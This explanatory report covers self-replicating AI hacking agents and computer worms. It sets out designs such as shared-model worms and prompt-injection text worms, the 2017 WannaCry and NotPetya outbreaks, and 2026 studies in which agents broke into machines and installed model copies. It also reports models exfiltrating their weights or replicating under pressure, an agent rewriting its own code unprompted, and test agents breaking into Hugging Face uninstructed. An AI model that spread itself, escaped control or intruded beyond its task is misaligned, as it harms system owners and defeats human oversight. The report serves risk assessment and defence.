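# Self-replicating AI hacking agents: how they could spread across borders and damage communications, energy and financial systems

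## What is a self-replicating hacking agent, and what did earlier worms do?

A self-replicating hacking agent is an AI system that breaks into a computer, sets up a working copy of itself there and repeats the process from the new machine. It combines features of computer worms and AI agents. A worm is malicious software that copies itself from one computer to the next without human help. Worms date from the 1980s, and two released in 2017 were plausibly the most expensive cyberattacks ever. An AI agent, a more recent technology, is a language model connected to tools so that it can carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one.

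Researchers have only recently demonstrated self-replicating hacking agents in the laboratory. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, had models break into test servers and install working copies of themselves there. A month later Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, reported releasing a worm run by a language model into a sealed network of test machines. The worry behind this research is that a population of such agents would have no single off switch, so defenders would have to find and disable every copy, in whatever country it was running.

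### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

A break-in usually starts from a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an outsider into a system. The flaw can be, for example, a programming error or a password that nobody changed after installation. An exploit is a working method of using the flaw, usually a piece of code. Finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits take different skills. Once a software maker learns of a flaw, it can publish an update that fixes it, called a patch, but this protects only the machines whose owners install it. The payload is the part of malicious software that does the damage, for instance by encrypting files for ransom or wiping a disk.

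*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) defines a worm as malware that can move from one system to another without the attacker having to compromise each one separately. Halstead and Righetti work at GovAI, a nonprofit that studies how to govern AI. Some worms need a victim to open an email attachment, but the more dangerous ones require no user action. Halstead and Righetti call the kind of exploit that makes the largest of these worms possible an "elite exploit". It requires no user action, lets an attacker run any code remotely with administrator rights or higher, and works on more than 10 million systems.

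A hacker who attacks companies by hand spends hours of skilled work on each one, whereas a worm's author does the work once, before release, and each further victim takes almost no extra work. But Guan and colleagues point out that a conventional worm carries a fixed set of exploits that its author chose in advance, and it can't infect a machine where none of them works. The outbreak ends once every machine has the right patches.

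### Putting a language model inside the worm

A language model is stored as a set of very large files. These files contain numbers, called weights, that hold what the model learned in training, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. Running a trained model to get output, called inference, takes memory and processing power. Capable models generally need a graphics processor (GPU) of the sort found in data centers. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models on their own servers and sell access through accounts, but anyone may download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's supervision.

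An agent consists of a model and a harness. On its own, the model only produces text. The harness is ordinary software that supplies the instructions, passes the model's text to tools such as a command line, returns the results and keeps a record of what has happened so far.

Guan and colleagues describe this change in worms as a move from "encoded logic" to "generated logic". A conventional worm runs attack steps that somebody wrote beforehand. An AI worm uses a language model to choose and carry out its attack on each new machine. It finds the computers it can reach, identifies the software a chosen target runs, chooses a possible way in, tries it, and reads the result. If the attempt fails, it can try another. Once it gets in, it installs a replica, a working copy of itself, which repeats the process from the new machine.

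Suppose an office has an old file server with a well-known flaw, a camera still on its factory password, and an up-to-date workstation whose owner uses the same password everywhere. A worm built to exploit the file server's flaw would infect the file server but not the other two devices. An agent could in principle break into all three, each by a different route, and patching the file server would close only one of those routes.

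Patching still helps because each closed hole removes a route. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which discusses the same worm, lists patching among the measures that still break its paths, along with cancelling stolen passwords, isolating infected machines and dividing a network into parts so that a break-in at one does not open the others (segmentation). Improvised attacks are also less reliable than prepared ones. Guan and colleagues call their agent's execution of exploits fragile and attribute its spread to persistence, since many active replicas can keep attacking a difficult target until one attempt works.

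AI can also contribute to a worm without being inside it. A person might use a model to find a vulnerability and write an exploit, then build the exploit into a conventional worm. Halstead and Righetti confine their risk estimates to this case and exclude worms that can rewrite themselves after release. The history of conventional worms is directly relevant to the case they cover, but applies only by analogy to worms that rewrite themselves.

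### Four designs

An agent consists of model weights, a harness and instructions. Designs for self-replicating agents differ in which of these parts the agent copies to the next machine and where the model runs.

| Design | What reaches each new machine | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Self-contained agent | Weights, software for running them, harness and instructions | Victims with a suitable GPU and enough disk space |
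| Shared-model worm | The harness; weights only where the machine is powerful enough | Capturing some GPU machines, and a connection to them from the weaker ones |
| Personality self-replicator | A few small text files and freely available agent software | An account with a model provider, a server to run on, and a way to pay for both |
| Text worm | A passage of text | AI assistants that store incoming text, act on it and pass it on |

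Air and colleagues tested the self-contained agent. A finished replica needs nothing from outside, but it is very large. The weights of one model they used came to about 119 gigabytes, more than 30,000 times the size of the 3.64-megabyte program file of WannaCry, one of the two 2017 worms. The victim also needs hardware that can run the model, which only a small fraction of the servers reachable from the internet have. Air and colleagues think that finding machines that are reachable, exploitable and equipped with the right GPUs is probably the main obstacle to this design outside the laboratory, but they expect the obstacle to shrink because capable models are getting smaller and GPUs more common. In some runs, the agent downloaded an open-weight model from a public site instead of copying the files from the previous victim. A commercial model whose weights are stored on its developer's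 servers could not spread in this way unless somebody, or the model itself, first copied the weights off those servers.

The shared-model worm of Guan and colleagues avoids the hardware problem. When it captured a machine with a GPU, it installed an open-weight model there. On weaker machines, including small networked devices, it installed only the harness, which sent requests to a captured GPU elsewhere. If a GPU machine became overloaded or went offline, the requests moved to another, so the worm didn't depend on any single machine. The attacker paid nothing for computing because it ran on the victims' machines. Because no AI company was involved in running the worm, company controls such as refusing requests or limiting use did not apply. The worm still depends on network connections, since the harness on a weaker machine can do nothing if it can't reach a captured GPU.

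A "personality self-replicator" is an agent at the opposite extreme of size. For example, OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular in early 2026, stores each agent's distinguishing features, such as its character and standing aims, in text files of about 50 kilobytes. The rest of the software is free to download, and the language model is typically a commercial one that the agent calls over the internet through an account. Copying such an agent takes about a second. It may not require hacking, because the agent could rent a server with its owner's login details or some money.

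The personality self-replicator is more lightweight but less independent, because it relies on services that others control. The model provider can close its account, the hosting company can shut down its server, and a payment firm can cut off its funds. None of these measures is certain to work for long, since the same files could run on a different provider's model or on an open-weight one. The files are also easy to alter, by accident or by the agent itself. Over many generations, the variants that persist and spread best would become the most common, without anyone planning it.

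A text worm spreads through written instructions, without copying any software. It exploits prompt injection, in which an AI system treats instructions hidden in an email or document as though they came from its user. If those instructions tell the system to repeat the whole passage in outgoing messages, the text can spread from assistant to assistant. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) describes two early versions. The first is what Lee and Tiwari call "prompt infection", in which malicious instructions pass between cooperating agents. The second is Morris-II, which Cohen and colleagues built to spread through email assistants and chains of documents without any action by a user. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) extends the method to several agent frameworks already in use, through files that the agents save and later reload.

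Air and colleagues rightly treat text worms as a separate threat. A text worm is a worm, but it is a hacking agent only in a loose sense, because the attacker's text merely redirects a model already running at the victim's end. It therefore cannot spread through an assistant that never forwards what it has read.

### Deliberate release and rogue replication

A person could deliberately release any of these designs, or an agent could start copying itself to new machines without its operator intending it, which is called rogue replication. METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described this as a distinct threat in 2024. Air and colleagues separate the two cases by capability (whether a system can replicate if it tries) and propensity (whether it will try). Rogue replication requires both, whereas a deliberate release requires only capability because the human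 supplies the motive.

Experiments in which researchers instruct an agent to copy itself therefore provide considerable evidence about what a criminal or a state could do, but very little about whether an agent would start copying itself unprompted. Air and colleagues say their own experiments measure only capability. They also think a rogue commercial model would face extra barriers, because it would have to get its weights out of its developer's systems and then find hardware powerful enough to run them.

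The record of conventional worms suggests a case in between, in which someone releases a program on purpose but it spreads further or does more than they intended. Halstead and Righetti observe that worms are hard to control and that many have caused serious accidental damage. The first famous worm did little besides cause such damage.

### The Morris worm and the years after it

On the evening of November 2, 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program onto the internet from a computer at MIT to hide its link to Cornell. According to a friend, Morris only wanted to see whether it could be done. The program had no destructive payload. It entered VAX and Sun-3 computers running Berkeley Unix, a common operating system at universities, through weak passwords and flaws in standard network software.

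The harm came from Morris's decision to let the program copy itself onto computers that already had it. He had planned for the program to check for an existing copy and leave the computer alone if it found one. But he expected administrators to defeat this check by making their machines falsely report that they had a copy, so he made the program copy itself anyway about one time in seven. This rate was far too high, and copies piled up on the same computers until the machines could do nothing else.

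Nobody knows how many computers the Morris worm infected. The usual figure is 6,000, but the programmer Paul Graham, who was present when the estimate was made, recalled that someone guessed the internet had 60,000 computers and that perhaps a tenth were infected. Clifford Stoll, a systems administrator who helped fight the worm, surveyed the network and found 2,000 infected computers within fifteen hours. Cleaning one often took two days. Regional networks disconnected from the national backbone for several days to avoid reinfection. Stoll put the total cost somewhere between $100,000 and $10 million, a wide range because so little had been measured. Morris received three years' probation in the first felony conviction under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and the Defense Department's research agency paid for a center at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate responses to network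 emergencies.

Stoll also concluded that the variety of operating systems on the network had limited the damage, because the worm would have disabled every computer if they had all run Berkeley Unix. Variety protects against attack code written for particular systems, but it should protect less against an agent that works out an attack for each machine. To test this, Guan and colleagues mixed Linux, Windows and small networked devices in their test network.

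Worms became a regular problem around 2000. Halstead and Righetti review researcher Tom Johansmeyer's list of 17 major worm attacks between 1998 and 2023, 13 of which occurred between 1999 and 2004. Most of those 13 spread by email. ILOVEYOU reached about 50 million systems in 2000. Many of the worms on the list did damage by flooding networks with traffic, and others by using infected machines to send spam or overload websites. Only four of the 17 encrypted, wiped or corrupted data.

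The attacks then became less frequent. Email providers began to filter attachments and spam. Microsoft started issuing regularly scheduled patches in 2003, explicitly in response to worms, and in 2004 it made automatic updating the default for Windows XP, which raised the share of up-to-date users from 5% to 90%. The list has no entries between Conficker in 2008 and 2017. Johansmeyer's figures for financial damage are unreliable, as Johansmeyer acknowledges, but Halstead and Righetti judge that the decline in attacks is real. This decline is the best available evidence that prompt patching works against worms with fixed attack code.

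### WannaCry, May 2017

WannaCry appeared on the morning of May 12, 2017, apparently first in Asia. It encrypted a computer's files and demanded $300 in Bitcoin, or $600 after three days. It spread without anyone having to click on anything. Each infected machine searched its own network and random internet addresses for Windows computers with a particular flaw, then broke into them using an exploit called EternalBlue. The US National Security Agency had developed EternalBlue, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had leaked it four weeks earlier.

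The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), an official audit of British public services, found that the attack affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. The National Health Service was among the worst-hit organizations, although the attackers had not singled it out. HFMA's *Cyber attack hit more than a third of trusts*, a summary of the audit for health service finance staff, reports that the attack disrupted 81 of England's 236 NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services, and infected another 603 NHS organizations, including 595 family doctors' practices. Five emergency departments had to divert some patients elsewhere.

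NHS England estimated that around 19,000 appointments had to be cancelled. The Herald reported that the estimate included 139 potential cancer referrals. Other coverage, such as BBC News' *NHS 'could have prevented' WannaCry ransomware attack*, gave a more cautious count of at least 6,900. The true total cannot be established because neither the health department nor NHS England knew how many family doctors' appointments were cancelled or how many ambulances were diverted.

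The outbreak slowed that same day, by luck. *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), written the next day by Marcus Hutchins, a 22-year-old British security researcher who published as MalwareTech, describes him checking a British platform for sharing information on cyber threats that morning. The WannaCry code contained a long nonsense web address that nobody owned, and Hutchins registered it for a small fee without knowing what effect this would have. The program tried to contact that address before doing anything else, and shut down if it got an answer. About seven hours after the first infections, new copies of WannaCry around the world began shutting down.

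The kill switch worked because every copy checked the same address, so registering that address once affected them all. But it did not recover files that WannaCry had already encrypted, and it failed on networks whose firewalls blocked the address. New versions appeared within days. The first two used different addresses, which other researchers quickly registered, and the next had no kill switch. In August 2018, fifteen months after the outbreak, a variant spread to 10,000 machines at the chipmaker TSMC and forced several factories to stop work temporarily.

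Victims could have avoided nearly all of this by installing a patch that Microsoft had released on March 14, 59 days before the attack. The security company Kaspersky Lab found that about 98% of the affected computers ran Windows 7, which the patch covered. Outdated hospital systems, which are often blamed, therefore explain little of the worldwide spread. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, noted that all the affected NHS organizations had the same weaknesses and could have taken simple steps to protect themselves.

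The US and British governments blamed North Korea for the attack, but North Korea denied responsibility. If the attack was meant to make money, it failed. By mid-June victims had made 327 payments, totaling about $130,000.

### NotPetya, June 2017

NotPetya came six weeks later, on June 27, and its creators took more care. They had secretly gained control of the update system for M.E.Doc, an accounting program that about 80% of Ukrainian companies used, and they sent the worm out as a routine update. It then spread within each organization's network but, unlike WannaCry, did not search the wider internet for victims. Halstead and Righetti take this as a sign that its creators wanted to confine the damage to Ukraine.

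The worm was probably disguised as ransomware. It demanded $300, but no payment could bring the data back. Ministries, banks, the Kyiv metro and the country's main mobile phone operators all reported infections, and the radiation monitoring system at the Chernobyl nuclear plant went offline. Oshchadbank, the state savings bank, did not return to full service until July 3. One Ukrainian official said the worm had wiped a tenth of the country's computers, half of them beyond recovery.

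The attempt to confine NotPetya to Ukraine failed because corporate networks cross borders. The Danish shipping company Maersk ran M.E.Doc on computers in Ukraine that were linked to its systems elsewhere, which allowed the worm to reach them. Other victims included the drugmaker Merck, the food company Mondelez, the French building materials group Saint-Gobain and FedEx's European subsidiary TNT Express. The worm also hit a number of companies in Russia, the country accused of launching it. The United States later indicted six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya and other attacks. Russia denies involvement.

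By then the patch had been available for 105 days, but installing it did not always keep NotPetya out, and nobody found a kill switch. NotPetya attacked unpatched machines with EternalBlue and a second leaked exploit. To get into patched machines, it collected passwords from each computer it infected and tried them on other computers on the network. One unpatched machine could therefore open up a network of patched ones. A patch stops a worm with fixed attack code only if the worm depends on the patched flaw, and a stolen password works just as well on an up-to-date machine.

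### What the 2017 worms cost

Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion of economic damage and NotPetya about $10 billion, and they show how they reached these figures. Other estimates for both are higher or lower, but most are given without any explanation of where they come from.

Halstead and Righetti found only one academic study of NotPetya's cost with a stated method, by Crosignani and colleagues. It added up the losses reported by eight large companies outside Ukraine, which came to $1.8 billion. It then compared those companies' customers with similar firms that had no connection to a victim, and found that the customers had lost a further $7.3 billion in revenue. The total of $9.1 billion, or about $12.4 billion in 2026 dollars, could be too high, because a sale that one company loses may go to a competitor or happen later. It could also be too low, because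 it leaves out governments and every company in Ukraine, where about three-quarters of the infections were. A rough allowance for the missing victims brings the figure to $17 billion.

Another method takes the Ukrainian finance minister's statement that the attack cost the country 0.5% of its GDP and scales that up to the other affected countries according to their income. It gives only $2.6 billion. The head of Ukraine's cyber police described such sums at the time as "rather arbitrary calculations". Halstead and Righetti reasonably put more weight on the academic study, but the estimates range from $2.6 billion to $17 billion, so the round figure of $10 billion is very rough.

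The WannaCry estimate is even less reliable. One published study put the cost to English hospitals at about £6 million. Halstead and Righetti scale this up to the whole health service and then to the world, which gives roughly $1 billion, but they say they have little confidence in the result. The British health department estimated the cost to the NHS at £92 million, more than fifteen times the £6 million figure. For an upper bound, Halstead and Righetti assume that each WannaCry infection cost as much as a NotPetya infection, which gives about $4 billion. This is probably too high, since NotPetya did more harm to the machines it infected.

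Both estimates count only economic losses, so they include the diverted ambulances and delayed cancer referrals only as a cost to the health service, if at all. Both attacks also did much less damage than the same exploits allowed, one because of a mistake in its code and the other because its creators held it back. Halstead and Righetti think worst-case versions could have cost about $100 billion.

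## Can AI agents break into computers and copy themselves?

AI agents have done both in laboratory tests. In 2026, three research teams published experiments in which AI agents gained control of other machines and set up working copies of a language model on them. The targets in all three were far easier to break into than a well-run company network, and no person or program tried to stop the agents. In December, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported that two newer models had broken into a much better protected test network, although that test involved no copying.

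To replicate, an agent has to break into a machine and then set up a model there. The second step usually means moving very large files, installing software on unfamiliar hardware, and checking that the copy works. Researchers tested these two skills separately before anyone combined them.

### Tests before 2026

In a 2025 study, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested only the copying step. They gave agents direct access to the target machine and asked them to make a working copy of themselves there. An agent running the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B succeeded in 70% of attempts, according to Air and colleagues. ("32B" means the model has 32 billion weights.) A fairly small model that anyone could download was therefore already able to copy itself to another machine once it was given access.

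RepliBench, published in 2025 by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, tests the separate abilities an AI would need to replicate itself. Its 86 tasks, in 20 families, cover obtaining resources such as money and computing power, getting a model's weights out of where they are stored, setting up on new hardware, and staying there for a long time. The researchers tested five leading models and concluded that none yet posed a credible threat of self-replication, though the models managed many of the components and were improving rapidly. The best performer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 families when it had ten tries at each task. By the institute's own measurements, success at replication tasks rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

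Scores on separate tasks can make an agent look more capable of replicating than it is, because replication fails if any step fails. An agent that completes each of eight steps 90% of the time will get through all eight only 43% of the time, if the failures are unrelated. Somebody therefore had to run the whole sequence to find out whether agents could replicate.

### The first complete replications

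In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the nonprofit Palisade Research got AI agents to break into computers and copy themselves. Most of their tests used two containers, sealed software environments that behave like separate machines, on a server with GPUs. The agent ran in one container, and the other held a small website that the researchers had written with a single, fairly simple flaw. They gave the agent one instruction to break in, find login details and install a working model on the target, and no human intervened after that. They counted a run as a success only if the new copy answered requests.

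| Model doing the work | Model it copied | Runs it refused | Working replicas in the other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 36 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 43 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 4 of 40 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 3 of 50 | 0 of 47 (0%) |
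| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 42 of 127 | 0 of 85 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 46 of 82 | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 77 of 124 | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 11 of 59 | 16 of 48 (33%) |

The Claude and GPT models could not copy themselves because their developers keep the weights private. They copied an open-weight model instead, so the 81% success rate for Claude Opus 4.6 measures how reliably a strong model can install a weaker one. The weaker model would then have to make further copies on its own. When Air and colleagues started replicas of Qwen3.5-122B against two further targets, only 9% of the runs without a refusal produced another working copy on the second target, and 6% on the third.

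GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B both had a 33% success rate, but the evidence is too weak to say that the open model "matches" the commercial one, as Air and colleagues do. The two had different harnesses, and the Qwen agent could hand the copying to a second agent with a fresh memory, while GPT-5.4 did everything in one session. GPT-5.4 also had to install a model more than four times as large. With so few runs, each model's true success rate could easily be 10 or 15 percentage points above or below 33%.

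The improvement over time is more convincing, since successive Claude models faced the same test under the same conditions. It came almost entirely from the copying stage. Claude Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, and Opus 4.5 did so in all 37, but together they produced only eight working replicas. Opus 4.6 was no better at breaking in, but it usually finished the installation. Qwen3.6-27B had failures at both stages. It took full control in 28 of 48 runs, copied the weights in 27 and had a working replica in 16. For the larger Qwen model, Air and colleagues attribute most of the late failures to the agent running out of working memory or to file transfers timing out. Both look like problems that better harnesses could reduce.

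In the experiment that drew the most attention, Air and colleagues used four machines rented from cloud companies instead of containers. The machines were in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave a single instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian machine. The agent broke into the American machine, installed its own weights and harness there, and started the copy. That copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the next one to the Indian machine, each time through a different flaw. The chain took 2 hours 41 minutes, and the last copy was working normally when the researchers stopped it.

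Crossing a border did not make the task harder, as one would expect on the internet. But the researchers had prepared the route. Each machine already stored the next target's address under a name that appeared in the instruction, and every target had a planted flaw and a suitable GPU. One successful chain is also not enough to estimate how often such chains succeed. In a container version in which copies also launched their successors without help, Qwen3.5-122B produced a working replica in 2 of 32 runs.

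### Refusals and unprompted attempts

The success rates exclude runs in which the model refused. This is the right way to count for a deliberate attacker, who can try again after a refusal or, with an open-weight model, train the refusals away. Someone who gave GPT-5.4 the instruction only once would have had a lower chance of success. Including refusals, it produced 12 working replicas in 82 runs, or 15%. Air and colleagues found that the Qwen models refused often but inconsistently. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 62% of runs against the first target, none against the second and 78% against the third.

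All of these agents were following an instruction to replicate. Air and colleagues summarize the mixed evidence on whether a model would try without one. The AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations as of December 2025. But Zhang and colleagues found that more than half of the models they tested tried to replicate when they controlled a cluster of machines and came under pressure to keep a service running. Greenblatt and colleagues found that Claude 3 Opus took apparent opportunities to copy out its own weights in 35–80% of trials after training on documents which said that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, the rate was 0.5%. Both groups of researchers set up situations that gave the models a reason to act, so their results show that such behavior is possible but not how common it would be in ordinary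 use.

### A worm in a 33-machine network

Palisade's agents did not have to find their own targets. In June, Guan and colleagues at the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and the software company ServiceNow tested whether a worm could do so, and whether it could spread through machines too weak to run a model. They built an imitation company network of 33 virtual machines, including servers, workstations and small networked devices, with operating systems ranging from Windows Server 2008 to recent versions of Linux. In each of 15 runs, the worm started on one machine in the network with no information about the others and ran for seven days.

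On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained administrator rights on 23.1 machines (70% of the network) and installed working replicas on 20.4 (62%). Replicas produced further replicas for an average of about five generations and a maximum of seven. The number of machines with working replicas varied only moderately between runs, with a reported spread of 3.2 around the average.

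The worm's attempts tended to fail at a different stage from those in Palisade's tests. It turned about 88% of the machines it controlled into replicas, compared with 16% for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models Palisade tested. The shared-model design probably explains much of the difference, because most of the machines needed only the harness.

Some of the planted flaws were old and well known, including the one WannaCry used in 2017. Three others became public only in 2026, after the worm's model had finished training, and the worm exploited them by reading published security advisories during the attack. This is the study's most important result for defenders, because an outbreak that starts exploiting new flaws as they become public could continue after owners patched the original ones. The experiment did not test whether the worm could discover unpublished flaws, and a store of files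 prepared by the researchers stood in for the internet.

The model was an unmodified open-weight one from 2025 that fits on a single data-center GPU. Earlier evaluations had dismissed models of this size as too weak for such attacks. Guan and colleagues argue that the models lacked technical information more than reasoning ability, and they built a harness that supplied the information when it became relevant. If they are right, a test that gives a small model only a general-purpose harness, as Palisade's did, will underestimate what a determined developer could get it to do. The result is limited, though, because the worm's performance depended on specialist engineering that the team has withheld.

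The experiment also simulated an outbreak already under way. The worm's reasoning first ran on GPUs outside the network, representing machines it had already captured, and moved to GPUs inside the network as it took them over. The worm therefore did not have to capture its first GPU without that help. All 33 machines had at least one planted vulnerability, and none ran software to detect or block attacks. However, the researchers chose not to give the worm any means of hiding, which a criminal would have had no reason to leave out.

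Guan and colleagues enforced their containment from outside the virtual machines, where the agent could not reach it. This precaution was justified because on several occasions the agent changed its own code after a failed attempt, although nobody had told it to and the design did not depend on it.

### TV boxes and other cheap devices

The Palisade and Toronto agents both relied on data-center GPUs. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) examined whether an agent could operate without them. Both work on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous uses of AI models. Their article covers several experiments that are easy to confuse, and only one involved spreading from device to device.

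In the most striking experiment, researchers bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes and divided a 26-billion-weight model among them, so that each box did a small part of the calculation. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, gives the price as about $55 a box and the speed as 0.39 tokens a second. A token is a word or part of a word, so a reply of 500 tokens would take more than 20 minutes. No agent spread during the experiment. The researchers set everything up by hand, as the Chinese news report *Claude团队又搞事* (量子位, 2026) points out. The experiment proves that a group of very cheap devices can run a moderately capable model, but not that an agent could capture and connect them.

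A second experiment tested whether Qwen3.5-9B, a model small enough for an ordinary home computer, could install and run another small model on nine types of unfamiliar machine. It succeeded on eight. According to 量子位, the hardware included Macs, a gaming GPU and the Jetson Nano, a small circuit board for hobbyists and robots. Most of Palisade's Claude runs had failed at installation a few months earlier, though they had to install a far larger model.

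The replication test used eight emulated Android devices (software imitations of real ones) behind a firewall. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model much stronger than the small models, had to spread a model with 8 billion weights across them. It reached all eight devices in four of the five trials and seven in the other.

That number needs two large qualifications. First, the devices accepted commands without any password, so taking them over required almost no hacking, and Saxton notes that the researchers themselves call the results an upper bound. Second, GLM-5.2 left behind a different model, not a copy of itself. Zhou and Freeman themselves found that models in that class can complete many of the steps of replication but make mistakes when they have to combine them. An outbreak that depended on those copies would probably have stalled. The researchers write, "We don't yet have a full rogue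 replicator."

Zhou and Freeman expect this to change soon. They calculate that if small models keep improving at their past rate, those with 30 billion weights or fewer will match GLM-5.2's performance on the simplified tests by the end of 2026. Even then, they would have matched it only on devices without passwords. Zhou and Freeman also expect such a replicator to be slow, taking days to double in number.

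### Worms made of text

Researchers had demonstrated text worms such as Morris-II by 2024, two years before Palisade's chain, but those demonstrations provide little evidence of hacking skill, because the attacker's text can do only what the assistant already has permission to do. That may still be a lot if the assistant can read a company's mail or run commands on its owner's computer.

In principle, an agent that breaks into computers could also send text to the AI assistants it finds there, and so reach systems it has no exploit for. None of the three replication studies tried this.

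### A better protected network

The AI Security Institute tests hacking ability on "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model has to hack its way from a starting point to a goal. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company. As in the Toronto and Palisade experiments, the builders had made sure there was a way in.

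They did not do so in Zero Energy, the range that the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes. It has stronger security controls and no planted route to compromise. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

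OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got through Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs without human help. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of the runs it completed, and its median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Constantin, the institute saw the Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments and build or repair their own tools, which no model had done on its ranges before.

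The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so customers using the public version should not expect the same performance. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the models a head start. The head start weakens a test that was meant to be hard, but it cannot explain why both Astra models always succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol never did, unless only the newer models could take advantage of it.

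Zero Energy tested only breaking in, and the models were not asked to install anything that would continue the attack. An agent built on either Astra model also could not have copied its own model to another computer, because OpenAI keeps the weights private.

### How much do the soft targets matter?

A security professional could fairly object that the three replication studies gave the agents easy targets. Palisade's websites each had one simple flaw and stored the login details for the whole machine where an intruder would find them, which real websites rarely do. They also had no firewall for web traffic and no limit on repeated attempts. Guan and colleagues concede that a network of only vulnerable machines is artificial, since real networks mix weak machines with hardened ones.

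The objection means that the 81%, the 70% of a network and the 39 devices out of 40 don't show the chance of success against a real organization. It weakens the Anthropic result most, because the researchers had removed most of the break-in from that test. It also weakens the Toronto figure more than the Palisade one. The Toronto worm's spread depended on how many vulnerable machines it could reach from each one it captured, so it might have stopped after a generation or two in a network with a few weak machines among many strong ones.

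Two other findings hold regardless of how vulnerable the machines were. One is the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, because once an agent controls a machine, installing a model there is about equally hard whether breaking in was easy or difficult. The other is the Toronto worm's use of flaws that became public after its model's training, which concerns what the worm could learn rather than how many machines were vulnerable.

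Part of the objection doesn't apply to Zero Energy, because its builders were trying to keep intruders out. Results on real products are less dramatic, but they also show that a model can attack some targets, though it fails on most of the difficult ones. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, reports on attempts to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in Irregular's top difficulty category, "elite" (unrelated to Halstead and Righetti's elite exploits).

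Many real targets are also poorly defended. The NHS organizations that WannaCry hit had all neglected simple precautions. 量子位 cites Kimwolf, a network of more than two million hijacked devices at its peak, mostly cheap Android TV boxes and routers. A worm can spread without entering the best-defended networks, though it may need to enter them if its purpose is to damage them.

No one has measured how long an agent would last against a competent security team. The AI Security Institute acknowledges that its ranges have lacked active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alerts, and the replication studies lacked them too. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion, which is longer than the Toronto worm's seven-day runs. But that figure comes largely from intruders who try to stay hidden, and a worm that scans a network and moves huge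 files is easier to detect.

### What no study has combined

| Test | Model that got in | What it left behind | Who picked the targets | How the targets were open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air and colleagues, open models | Qwen | The same model | Researchers | Planted flaws |
| Air and colleagues, commercial models | Claude or GPT | A Qwen model | Researchers | Planted flaws |
| Guan and colleagues | An open-weight model from 2025 | The same model on GPU machines, the harness on others | The worm, inside the test network | Planted flaws |
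| Zhou and Freeman, emulated devices | GLM-5.2 | A much smaller model | The agent, inside the test network | No password |
| AI Security Institute | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Nothing | The agent, inside the test network | No planted route |

No published test has had a single agent find vulnerable machines on the open internet, break into a network that people are defending, install a copy of its own model, and repeat the process from there. None of these agents has started replicating without being told to.

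The models that got through Zero Energy cannot copy themselves to a new machine, and the open-weight models that can do so have succeeded only against easy targets. This separation depends partly on who holds which weights. An agent could combine both abilities if someone released an open-weight model that hacks as well as the Astra models, or stole the Astra weights. It would still need to find enough suitable hardware and survive the defenders' response.

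## Have AI agents already spread where nobody meant them to?

This has partly happened. In 2026, AI agents broke into other organizations' computers during tests and ran their own code there, although nobody had told them to. In the largest incident, in July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models and datasets. However, no published incident involves an agent setting up a working copy of its own model on an outside machine without being told to.

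### Capability and propensity

The researchers ordered the agents to replicate, so the laboratory replication rates measure capability but not propensity, which is how likely an agent is to try when nobody has told it to.

Intrusion and replication are also separate behaviors, so if an agent breaks into a company's systems to look for a file, that is only weak evidence that it would copy itself.

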